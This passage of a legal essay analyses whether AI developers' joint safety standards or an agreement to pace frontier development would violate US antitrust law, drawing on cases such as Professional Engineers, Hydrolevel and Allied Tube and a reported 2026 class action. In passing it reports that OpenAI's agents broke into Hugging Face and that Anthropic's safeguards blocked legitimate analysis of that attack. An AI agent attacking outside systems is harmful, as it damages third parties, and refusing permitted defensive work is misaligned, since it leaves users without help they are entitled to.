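The Justice Department sued in 1972. The Society replied that price competition would lead engineers to bid unrealistically low and then save money on the design, endangering people who used the finished buildings and bridges. The developers' argument for a joint AI standard is similar.

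In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), all eight justices who took part agreed that the Society's ban on competitive bidding was unlawful. The lower courts had not determined whether price competition would make buildings less safe, and the Supreme Court thought they did not need to. Under the rule of reason, courts ask whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. Defendants cannot argue that competition is bad for their industry, because Congress had already decided that competition generally produces better goods and services, including safer ones. The Court called the Society's defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It added that many products, including drugs and aircraft components, can seriously harm people if badly made, and that an exception for dangerous goods would amount to repealing the statute.

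*Professional Engineers* can be read to mean that safety can never justify a restraint. An unnamed antitrust expert on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel comes close to this reading, arguing that the case may bar courts from weighing benefits unrelated to competition against harm to competition. The expert also fears that if courts consider safety, they will soon have to consider many other social goals. The Supreme Court gave this reading some support in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), when it rejected the argument that the NCAA deserved more lenient treatment because college sport serves wider social purposes.

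The 1978 opinion does not go quite that far. The Court accepted that a profession's ethical rules can "regulate and promote" competition and can properly address deception. It also noted that the ban covered both simple and complicated projects, for experienced and inexperienced clients. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, thought the opinion might be too strict about ethical rules that somewhat limit competition, and wanted to leave that question open.

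The other reading is that safety counts when it improves the product or helps buyers choose. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe AI models are, and a common test could help them compare. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to condemn a dental association's limits on its members' advertising without a fuller inquiry, partly because patients have trouble checking what dentists claim. In *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023), the federal appeals court for California accepted security and privacy as benefits to competition, because Apple's restrictions on apps gave customers a choice between its more closed system and Google's Android.

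*Epic* is an imperfect precedent for a joint standard because Apple used security to distinguish its product from a rival's, whereas a common minimum makes rival products more alike. Developers would have to argue that customers buy more AI services when they can trust all of them, or that companies can still compete by exceeding the minimum.

This second reading fits the cases better, but it covers only part of AI safety. If a filter stops attackers from taking over a customer's AI agent, the customer gets a better product. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens mainly protects people who never bought the product, and may make it less useful to some biologists. To justify protecting those outsiders, the developers would have to argue, as the engineers did, that competition leaves too much risk. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the danger is catastrophic and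 falls largely on strangers, but the Supreme Court has never accepted this argument for a private agreement between competitors.

### Less restrictive ways to get the same benefit

If the developers prove a benefit to competition, the plaintiff can propose a less restrictive rule that would achieve it about as well and at a similar cost. For example, instead of banning the release of models below a certain safety score, the developers could publish the scores and let customers decide. A standard could also specify how well a filter must work and let each company design its own.

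In *Alston*, the Supreme Court warned judges against rejecting a rule merely because they could imagine a slightly less restrictive one. If the plaintiff can't show a workable, less restrictive alternative, federal courts in California and the other western states must still weigh the rule's harm to competition against its benefits. The judges in *Epic* confirmed this requirement, although they doubted that it was useful.

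Publishing scores helps only people who choose a product, so developers who defend a mandatory filter face a dilemma. If they argue that the filter gives customers a safer product, the plaintiff can answer that publishing scores would be enough. They could argue instead that it protects strangers, which published scores would not do, but the court may refuse to count that benefit.

### A standard with five clauses

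Imagine that four leading developers, some of which also rent out computing power, sign a standard to stop their models from helping people make dangerous pathogens. It has one clause for each type of cooperation:

1. Each developer gives every new model the same 500-question test and publishes the score.
2. Each tells the others within three days how any user got past its safeguards.
3. None releases a model that scores above 60 percent without a filter that blocks at least 95 percent of a fixed set of dangerous requests.
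4. None sells computing power to a developer that has released a high-scoring model without such a filter.
5. None trains a more capable model until an independent laboratory confirms that all four filters work.

All five are agreements, because the developers signed them. The other steps lead to different results.

| Clause | Likely test | Main benefit | Main objection | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
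| 1. Common test | Rule of reason | Buyers can compare models | The test may favour its authors' methods | Lawful, fairly clear |
| 2. Warnings | Rule of reason | Everyone can repair a weakness sooner | Warnings may reveal product plans | Lawful if technical |
| 3. Required filter | Probably rule of reason | Safer products | Customers lose the option of an unfiltered model | Disputed |
| 4. Refusal to sell | Either | More developers use filters | Excludes a competitor | Disputed, high risk |
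| 5. Training limit | Quite possibly per se | Time to repair the filters | Restricts output and innovation | Probably unlawful |

The first clause restricts very little. Each developer can still release a model with a terrible score, and customers learn something useful.

The second resembles the exchanges covered by the federal agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity. According to Mondaq, the statement concerned technical information, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, not prices, output or strategic plans. A warning about a released model fits that description better than a report on an unreleased one. State attorneys general have asked the federal agencies not to adopt fixed safe harbours for information sharing, as the law firm Wiley reports in *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*.

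*Professional Engineers* creates the most uncertainty about the third clause. In the developers' favour, each can design its own filter, release models whenever it likes and compete by offering more protection. But the developers would need evidence for the 95 percent figure. If filters that block 80 percent of requests stopped nearly all serious attempts, a plaintiff could argue that the higher figure imposes an unnecessary cost that small developers would struggle to pay. The developers would also have to explain why a vetted university laboratory could not have an unfiltered model.

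The leading case for the fourth clause is *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), in which the Supreme Court reserved the per se rule mainly for boycotts by companies with market power or control over something that a competitor needs. Computing power could easily qualify. When the social media company X sued advertisers for an alleged boycott, they answered that they had not cut X off from any necessary input, according to Gibson Dunn's *Texas Antitrust 2025 Year End Update* (2026). Three developers that controlled most of the available chips would have trouble making the same claim.

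Basing the boycott on an outside standard might not help either. Gibson Dunn's *Texas Antitrust 2026 Second Quarter Update* (2026) describes court orders that bar three advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP Media and Publicis, from agreeing with competitors to restrict or direct advertising spending based on third parties' standards. The companies accepted the orders in a settlement, so no court ruled on whether their conduct was illegal, but the case indicates how the current government views such agreements.

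The fifth clause stops each developer from deciding for itself when to build a better product, the decision that matters most to competition. A court could condemn it per se. Under the rule of reason, the developers would have to show that slower training benefits competition itself, but their real reason for the clause is that competition is moving too fast. They might reply that a catastrophe would leave no market to protect. To accept that argument, judges would have to predict a disaster and endorse the developers' own remedy for it. *Professional Engineers* gives them good grounds to leave the matter to Congress.

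The fifth clause, which limits training, would also make the first two, on test scores and warnings, harder to defend. Test scores and warnings help developers and their customers, but combined with a training limit they also let each developer check whether its rivals are complying, much as a cartel's members audit one another. Developers that want the first two clauses would be safer putting them in a separate agreement.

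### The September 2026 lawsuit

The first major test of these questions is *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent paying subscribers to those services nationwide. According to Stan, they want triple damages, a court order against the alleged agreement, and a jury trial.

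The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly. They say Amodei's essay was the offer, and that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly accepted it the same day, Musk by sharing the essay with the comment "Dario is right". Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to the July statement by AI company employees. That statement mentioned the competitive pressure on companies "not to unilaterally slow" their work.

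The plaintiffs claim that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They do not dispute that AI could be dangerous, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, has said that it "could kill us all" if private agreements control its safety. They also do not object to a company slowing down alone, and they accept the companies' right to ask for regulation or an exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue, as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This is essentially the reasoning of *Professional Engineers*, so evidence that the companies were sincere about safety would be a weak defence.

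It is less certain that they made an agreement. Stan reports that the complaint contains no internal documents, minutes or confidential witnesses, and relies on executives' public statements and press coverage. The plaintiffs treat this as a strength, describing a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". But the public statements do not set a speed, a date or a limit on any model. Miller describes the rivals as endorsing "variations" of the proposal, which makes it harder to identify what all four accepted. Musk's three words could mean he would slow down, or only that he found the essay persuasive.

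The plaintiffs' best evidence may be the talks with Anthropic and Google that OpenAI's Chris Lehane confirmed. The subscribers who sued in *Twombly* had no such evidence of actual talks between rivals. The talks would help the plaintiffs most if they could show that the companies discussed pace, but Lehane described them only as work on safety, and he did not mention SpaceXAI.

The complaint also cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their plan was legally risky. The request may show that they understood the law, but a company that asks for permission to make an agreement may not have made one yet. Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption is also ambiguous. In the passage Fortune quotes, he proposed to start "the work of providing this confidence", which could refer to safety testing as easily as to a slowdown.

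A judge would also consider whether each company had its own reasons to slow down. OpenAI had an obvious one after its models attacked Hugging Face. The plaintiffs could cite Anthropic's later decision to postpone pretraining as an actual delay, but Anthropic presented it as its own choice. To connect such delays to an agreement, the plaintiffs would need evidence that slowing down was against a company's interest unless its rivals did the same. The July statement's remark about competitive pressure could help show this, although the signatories were asking for government action, and antitrust law generally protects joint requests to the government.

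Two appeals court rulings on hotel pricing show how much the details matter. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Third Circuit revived claims that Atlantic City casino hotels had fixed room rates through shared software. The plaintiffs alleged that the hotels supplied current, private data and knew that their competitors did too. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the court hearing the AI case, upheld the dismissal of a similar suit about Las Vegas hotels. The cases involved different allegations and arguments, so the result of the AI case cannot be predicted from them. But judging by reports on their complaint, the AI subscribers have no comparable detail about what the companies exchanged.

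Harm may be even harder to prove than agreement. The plaintiffs sued within a week of the essay, before an agreement made that day could plausibly have delayed many products. A threat of future harm can support a court order, but damages require an actual loss, so the plaintiffs would have to show which better model they would have received, and when. Judge Rita Lin of the same federal court recently dismissed claims that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation. Legal 500 reports that the consumers in that case had no evidence that they would otherwise have got better search options. The AI subscribers could try to use the companies' release plans as evidence, but they would normally get those documents only if their complaint survives a motion to dismiss.

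So far, the reported disputes have been mostly about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and send the claims against it to arbitration, a private process outside the courts. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge then refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, published on 16 November). On 19 November, Legal 500 described the main question, whether the companies could lawfully agree to slow down, as still undecided. The court may never answer it, because the case will end first if the judge finds that the complaint does not plausibly describe an agreement.

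## How standard-setting has been used to exclude rivals or hold back safety

Courts have dealt with harmful safety standards in other industries since at least the 1960s. Companies have used such standards to keep a rival's product off the market, and have also agreed not to exceed a minimum level of safety. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court quoted a legal treatise's warning that standardisation can both exclude rival producers and end competition on quality. Exclusion usually leaves an angry competitor who can sue. An agreement to do the minimum is harder to detect, because outsiders rarely see the improvements that companies chose not to make.

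### Gas burners without gas

Radiant Burners made a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas suppliers and burner manufacturers, tested such products and put a seal of approval on those that passed. In its amended complaint, Radiant Burners (1958) alleged that the tests followed no fixed, objective standard and that competing manufacturers and two gas suppliers had seats on the committee that decided the results. The association refused to give the burner its seal. The two suppliers then refused to provide gas for the burner, so their customers could not use it.

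The trial court dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court revived it in *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961), as the federal government had urged. The justices held that the allegations, if true, described an unlawful conspiracy, even though the victim was only one manufacturer.

Radiant could still have tried to persuade customers that its burner was safe without the seal, but they couldn't use the burner without gas. In *Allied Tube*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited the case as an example of the stricter scrutiny that companies face when they jointly enforce a private standard rather than just agree on one. An AI developer that failed a joint safety test could be shut out in a similar way if suppliers refused to provide it with computing power.

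### A letter about boilers

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes safety codes that many federal regulations and state laws incorporate by reference. In the early 1970s, one part of its boiler code covered low-water fuel cutoffs, which shut off a boiler's fuel before it runs dry. McDonnell & Miller had long been the leading manufacturer of these devices, according to Quimbee's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corporation*. Hydrolevel, a newcomer, developed a cutoff with a time delay and won one of McDonnell & Miller's customers.

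James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurance company. McDonnell & Miller then sent ASME a letter, which James had helped draft, asking whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. ASME's staff passed it to Hardin, who prepared an "unofficial response" that in effect declared Hydrolevel's product unsafe. An ASME employee signed the response, which went out on ASME's stationery, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers. Hydrolevel asked ASME for a correction, but customers remained wary even after the responsible committee had replied.

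McDonnell & Miller and the insurance company settled, but ASME continued to contest the case, arguing that it should not have to pay for what two volunteers had done for their own employers. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable by six votes to three because the men had appeared to act with its authority. If standards bodies were liable only for conduct they had approved, the Court reasoned, they would have an incentive to know as little as possible about what their volunteers did. After a second trial on damages, ASME settled for $4.75 million.

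A competitor shut Hydrolevel out by influencing how the code was interpreted, without changing its text. AI standards would probably be even easier to misuse this way, since they would use terms such as "adequate safeguard" that someone has to interpret for each new model. If that person works for a competitor of the model's developer, a short interpretation could do as much damage as a biased rule.

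### A vote on plastic pipe

The most influential electrical code in the United States comes from the National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members in 1988. Many state and local governments copy the code into law with little or no change. In 1980 the code approved only steel for a common type of conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls and floors. A company called Indian Head had begun to sell plastic conduit, which was more flexible and cheaper to install, and it asked the association to approve plastic too. There was some scientific basis for concern that plastic conduit might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. One of the association's expert panels still supported the proposal, which then needed a simple majority at the annual meeting.

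Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, met other steel companies and sales agents to plan their response. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic. Allied recruited 155 of them, including the wife of a national sales director. The steel companies paid more than $100,000 in fees and expenses, and their group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how and when to vote. None of the recruits spoke at the meeting to explain their opposition. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390 and would have passed without the recruits' votes. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which replied that the steel companies had got round its rules without breaking them.

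The jury in Indian Head's lawsuit agreed that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and had acted at least partly out of a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. It still found Allied liable because Allied had subverted the association's process and could have expressed its opposition in a less restrictive way. The jury awarded $3.8 million in damages, which the law triples.

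Antitrust law does not punish companies for jointly lobbying the government. Allied argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that trying to influence the code was a form of lobbying, since governments routinely adopted it. The Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two, because no government had given the association official authority and some of the people who voted on the code stood to profit from the result. Allied was therefore liable for the harm the code caused in the market independently of its adoption by governments. The jury had awarded nothing for harm that followed from adoption, so the Court did not rule on whether Allied would be liable for that too.

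AI developers might likewise hope that a regulator will adopt the standard they write. Under *Allied Tube*, neither that hope nor sincere concern about a competitor's product will protect them from antitrust liability if they use the standard-setting process to exclude the competitor.

### Agreements to do no better than the minimum

In 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had used their cooperation on pollution controls to delay those controls since 1953. Time reported that the federal government had encouraged this cooperation, and that car exhaust caused about 60 percent of US air pollution. The department alleged, for example, that in 1961 the companies had agreed not to fit a device for recycling engine gases to cars outside California until the 1963 models, although they could have done so a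 year earlier. The lawsuit became known as the "smog conspiracy" case, according to Pop History Dig.

*United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1969) never reached trial. A grand jury had examined the evidence for 18 months without bringing criminal charges, and the companies refused any settlement that required them to admit liability. A federal court in California approved a consent decree, a settlement with the force of a court order. The allegations therefore remain unproven, but the decree shows what kinds of cooperation the government considered dangerous. Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982) says the companies could not share confidential information about emission controls or conspire to present a united front to regulators.

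The court's later *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) relaxed these terms, allowing the carmakers to make joint statements to regulators and do otherwise lawful joint research. They still could not agree to delay a device, to limit one another's choice of installation dates, or not to file their own statements with a regulator. The last restriction matters because, if every carmaker says that a device will take three more years, the regulator has nobody to contradict them.

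The European Commission decided a similar case in July 2021, this time with admissions from the companies. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, sold diesel cars that cleaned their exhaust with a urea solution called AdBlue. A car that injects more AdBlue removes more nitrogen oxides, but it needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and shared an understanding of average AdBlue consumption. Each then knew that the others would not try to clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission penalised them for agreeing not to compete on cleaner exhaust, and did not accuse them in this case of exceeding the legal emission limits.

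The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limits to technical development, with no price fixing or division of markets, and it reduced the fines partly for that reason. It also told the companies that it had no concerns about their cooperation on a standard opening for filling the tank, common quality standards for AdBlue, and software to control the dose, none of which settled how clean a car would be.

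BMW and Volkswagen also faced an American antitrust inquiry, over a deal to cut emissions. In July 2019 they, Ford and Honda announced that they had agreed with California to meet stricter emission limits than the Trump administration was planning. The Justice Department opened the inquiry within weeks and closed it in February 2020 without charges. In June 2020 John Elias, a lawyer in its antitrust division, told a House committee that the division's leaders had ordered the inquiry the day after President Trump attacked the deal on Twitter.

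No court ruled on the California deal, so it sets no precedent, but it differed from the AdBlue agreement in important ways. A state government negotiated the limits, the companies announced them openly, and each company could still build cars cleaner than the limits required. The inquiry also shows that an agreement to do more for safety can prompt an investigation, particularly if the government of the day dislikes its aim.

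### How a minimum for AI could become a ceiling

Suppose four developers adopt the minimum from the earlier example, a filter that blocks 95 percent of dangerous requests. One of them then finds a method that blocks 99.5 percent, so that 5 dangerous requests in 1,000 get through instead of 50. Using it costs 1 unit of profit. If customers value the improvement, a developer that offers it alone might take 2 units of profit from each of its three rivals and gain 5 overall. Each rival would rather spend 1 than lose 2, so they all adopt the better filter. All four developers then have the same customers as before, but each makes 1 unit less profit.

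If the developers agreed in advance to stay at 95 percent, each would save that unit, but ten times as many dangerous requests would get through. Competition reduced safety in the earlier game between two companies, but it improves safety here because customers can see which filter is better and care enough to switch. Both situations could exist in the same industry. Businesses might compare how well AI agents resist hackers, for instance, but give little thought to whether a model would help a stranger make a pathogen. A joint minimum would do the most good on risks that customers ignore. An agreement not to exceed that minimum would do the most harm where customers do choose products for their safety.

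A minimum standard could also become a ceiling without any secret agreement, if companies can defend themselves in court by showing that they met it. US law has long limited that defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most tugs had none. The court said that an entire industry could be too slow to adopt a new device. Zephyr Teachout, in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), argues that liability made cars safer and forced drugmakers to disclose risks that regulators had missed. She fears that AI developers would escape this pressure if they were allowed to collude. To preserve the pressure, a court would have to treat compliance with a joint AI standard as evidence of reasonable care, not as conclusive proof.

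### Small developers and open-weight models

Safety tests and audits cost roughly the same however much a developer earns, so they take a larger share of a small developer's revenue. If they cost $10 million a year, a developer with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1 percent of it on them, while one with revenue of $20 million would spend half. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes this objection from the political right, contrasting audits with liability, which grows with the harm a product does.

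A company also gains if the standard requires what it already does. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticises Amodei from the left for wanting the government to impose Anthropic's existing testing and auditing practices on its rivals. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but a sincere company can still favour its own methods.

The usual reply is to exempt small companies. SB 53 places its heavier duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for whom the same $10 million would be at most 2 percent of revenue. This solves most of the cost problem, although a developer just below the threshold might have a reason to stay below it unless the duties increase gradually. The American Conservative is critical of such thresholds, pointing out that Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, limited his Depression-era plan for government-backed cartels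 to companies with at least 50 employees. But this shows only that a cartel can have a threshold. Swope's trade associations were meant to keep prices high, and a safety test need not do that.

Exempting small developers also creates risks. A small developer that releases a dangerous model endangers people who never dealt with it, and an accident may turn governments and customers against the whole industry. Low revenue is poor evidence that a model is harmless. An exemption would make more sense if it depended on what the model can do, with public money to help small developers pay for the tests.

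Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download, change and run the model. Users can remove a filter, and the developer cannot recall the model if someone later discovers a danger. A standard that required a permanent filter, or the ability to withdraw a model, would in effect ban open weights. A revenue threshold would not help Meta, whose open models Townhall considers the most exposed to new rules.

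The industry is divided over open-weight models. In July 2026 Cohere and most of the largest AI companies signed a letter supporting them by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, but Anthropic did not (Nichols, 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*). The American Conservative suspects that these models are the real target of Amodei's proposals, though it concedes that he does not mention them. It has better evidence that open-weight models are useful. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face could not use Anthropic's models to analyse the attack because their safeguards restricted questions about cybersecurity, so it used GLM, an open-weight Chinese model.

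That example also explains the worry, since an attacker could have used GLM just as freely. Townhall estimates that Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If so, a dangerous ability that the leading developers put behind a filter could be available unfiltered about four months later. A rule against open weights might therefore protect the public, the leading developers' profits, or both, as the vote against plastic conduit might have.

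The electrical code eventually permitted plastic conduit in its 1984 edition, but only in buildings less than three storeys high, where people could escape the fumes more easily. An AI standard could similarly allow developers to publish the weights of any model that scores below a set level on tests for biological or cyber weapons. Developers of open-weight models would still have reason to object if closed-model companies alone chose that level.

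### Who should write the rules

Aidan Gomez of Cohere accepts that AI needs safety rules but objects to who would write them under Amodei's proposal. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he compares the proposal to the US system for credit ratings. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission officially recognised three bond-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers of the bonds, and published no criteria by which others could qualify. The Commission recognised several more agencies over the next twenty-five years, but mergers brought the number back to three. Those three went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. This history supports his warning that a few officially approved evaluators can be both hard to challenge and badly wrong.

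Gomez also cites the exemption from European competition law that carmakers obtained in 1985. They had argued that cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers needed to control who sold and repaired them. He would rather the public and government found solutions in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*).

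Others doubt that the developers need special permission at all. Teachout says companies can share safety information without colluding. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". According to Townhall, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, told the companies to stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended so they could "form a cartel". One expert on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel opposed a general exemption because industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another expert thought a standards body could deal with AI safety under existing law.

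These critics have a strong case against letting a few developers write binding rules in private, but a weaker one against common rules in general, because unsafe developers put everyone else at risk. Leaving the decision to government would not guarantee an open market either. The Civil Aeronautics Board, Townhall's own example, was a federal agency, and it approved no new major airline in 40 years.

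### Procedural safeguards

In *Allied Tube*, the Supreme Court explained that antitrust law tolerates private standard-setting among competitors only if safeguards prevent members with a financial interest from biasing the result. Following the association's rules is no defence if they are too weak to prevent such bias. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards bodies, has detailed requirements for these safeguards. The federal government's Circular A-119 lists similar requirements to describe the private standards bodies that agencies should prefer.

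Both begin with open participation. Anyone directly affected by a standard can take part, and high fees must not keep them out. For AI, that would include small developers, publishers of open-weight models, customers, and people who study the risks. But openness alone would not have helped Indian Head, because the steel companies used it to bring in 230 voters.

Balanced voting makes that tactic much less effective. ANSI's rules divide voters into groups by interest, such as producers and users, and for safety standards normally allow no group more than a third of the seats. On a committee of 30, AI developers would have at most 10. If approval required two thirds of the votes, those 10 could not pass or block a standard by themselves. The balance would be false if the academics and auditors in the other seats depended on the developers for money or future jobs. The civil engineers' society,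 ASCE (2011), concludes from *Hydrolevel* that committees need a balance of interests and that all members should fully disclose their own interests.

The scheme in *Hydrolevel* would have been harder to carry out if the standards body had published its reasons. ANSI requires standards bodies to consider written objections and tell the objectors what they decided and why. An AI standards body could apply the same rule to its interpretations, name the people who wrote them, and bar anyone whose employer competes with the company concerned from writing them. It would have to withhold some details, such as the exact questions in a test about pathogens, but it could show them to the developer that failed the test.

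An appeal is useful only if the people who hear it can consider more than whether anyone broke a rule. Indian Head's appeal failed because the board asked whether the steel companies had broken a rule, not whether the vote reflected the evidence about plastic. An AI developer would need an appeal panel that has no ties to its competitors and can order a new test. It would also need a quick decision, since most AI models are long out of date after three years, the time between revisions of the electrical code.

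Developers also need the freedom to exceed the standard, which the carmakers gave up in the AdBlue agreement. A joint AI standard could explicitly allow each developer to adopt stronger safeguards without telling the others in advance, publish its own test results, and inform regulators separately if it thinks the minimum is too low. A developer that had found the 99.5 percent filter could then use it immediately, and the regulator would learn that it was possible to do better than 95 percent.

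## Forms of permission in US law

Fair procedures make a joint standard easier to defend, but developers still can't be sure in advance that it is lawful. Several legal instruments can give them that assurance, at least in part. The protection each one gives depends on who could still sue. A federal agency can promise only that it will not sue, which leaves others free to do so, while Congress can change the law for everyone.

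### Why an official's approval gives no immunity

In the mid-1930s, a group of large American oil companies bought surplus gasoline from small refiners to keep it from pushing prices down. When the government prosecuted them, they argued that federal officials had known about and supported the purchases. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), holding that officials who "winked at" the purchases could not make them legal. Congress had created a formal procedure for approving such programmes, and the companies had not obtained approval under it.

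The Sherman Act is a statute, and officials cannot suspend it for an agreement they support. No agency has a general power to waive antitrust law, so the waiver that Amodei requested in September is harder to grant than it sounds. Even if an official chaired the developers' meetings, subscribers could still sue over what the developers agreed there. Airlines can discuss schedules at crowded airports with officials present because a statute provides for those meetings, but AI developers have no such statute.

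Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, made a more modest offer in September 2026, when he said that anyone at a frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq. Developers could learn at a meeting which parts of a plan worry the Department, but they could not rely on what they heard. The *Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure* forbids any oral clearance that claims to bind the Department, and companies can rely only on a signed letter.

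### Business review letters

A business review letter states whether the Justice Department currently intends to challenge proposed conduct. Companies must apply in writing before they act, and disclose every relevant document and any oral side agreement. The Department can refuse to answer. Its letter applies only to the companies that joined the request, so if four developers received a letter about a joint standard, a fifth that signed the standard later would have to make its own request.

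The letter does not bind courts or private plaintiffs, and the Justice Department may change its mind. It is most useful against criminal charges, which only the Department can bring. According to the procedure, the Department has never prosecuted companies for conduct it had said it would not challenge, provided they had disclosed everything.

On 8 July 2026 Dina Kallay, a deputy head of the Antitrust Division, issued an "open invitation" to new applicants to the programme, which had been inactive since 2021. Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice* (2026) counts more than 150 letters between 1991 and 2021. The Department usually took three to six months to reply, and the law firm expects it may now take longer because the Division is short of staff. A developer that has just found a dangerous weakness in a rival's model can't wait that long. During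 the COVID-19 pandemic, however, the Department aimed to answer health and safety requests within seven days, and issued six letters under this faster process, according to the Justice Department's *Spotlight on Response to COVID-19*.

The Justice Department (2020) sent one of them to Eli Lilly, AbCellera, Amgen, AstraZeneca, Genentech and GSK. The six companies were developing or preparing to make monoclonal antibodies, copies of natural immune proteins, to treat COVID-19. Few factories in the world could produce them on an industrial scale, and adapting one to a new antibody could take several months. One estimate put demand for a COVID-19 antibody at 25 million doses or more, nearly half of all the antibody doses sold in the United States in 2019. No manufacturer could have met that demand alone, even if it had stopped making its other antibody drugs.

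Nobody yet knew which antibody would work. The companies wanted to tell each other what factory capacity, equipment and raw materials they had available, so that they could quickly make large amounts of whichever treatment succeeded. They applied on 15 July, and on 23 July the Department replied that it did not intend to challenge the exchange. Its statement would hold for a year. The Department reviewed the request although some of the work had already begun, which would normally have ruled out a review.

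Competitors that share information about capacity can use it to restrict output and raise prices. The Department allowed this exchange because the companies planned to use the information to produce more. It also relied on limits they had proposed. Each would decide independently how much capacity to offer, and would reveal only that amount. They would not discuss prices or costs or decide together which customers to serve, and they would end the exchange when the pandemic no longer required it. They would also continue to compete in research. The Department warned that it would be concerned if they jointly moved capacity away from other antibody drugs to reduce supply.

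AI developers could model a request on this letter if they wanted to share tests for pathogen risks or warnings about failed safeguards. They could promise to exchange only technical information, to keep their release dates to themselves, and to stop after a year unless the Department renewed its approval. The letter's reasoning would not fit a pacing agreement, because the drug companies cooperated to supply more of a product sooner, whereas the developers would be agreeing to delay better models. The Department could still decline to challenge such an agreement, but the letter would give the developers little help in persuading a court.

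On 5 August 2026, less than a month after Kallay's invitation, the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 business review letter to Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises investors on how to vote their shares. In *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, Lent and Schwartz (2026) discuss the two announcements together to show the value and limits of such guidance.

The withdrawal is weaker evidence against the Department's reliability than its timing suggests. The letter had lasted 39 years and was based on ISS's statement that it would not advise on companies' business operations. The Department says ISS now gives such advice. But the Department also objected to how concentrated the market is, with ISS and one competitor holding more than 90 percent. Developers with a letter would therefore have to watch for changes in their industry as well as in their own conduct.

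The developers would also have to accept publication of their request. The Department publishes the request and its answer together, and the supporting documents within 30 days, unless the applicant shows good cause for a delay. A description of an unrepaired weakness in a model would probably be good cause. Publication lets customers and smaller rivals object, which they could not do if the developers had only talked to an official in private.

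### Guidance for all companies

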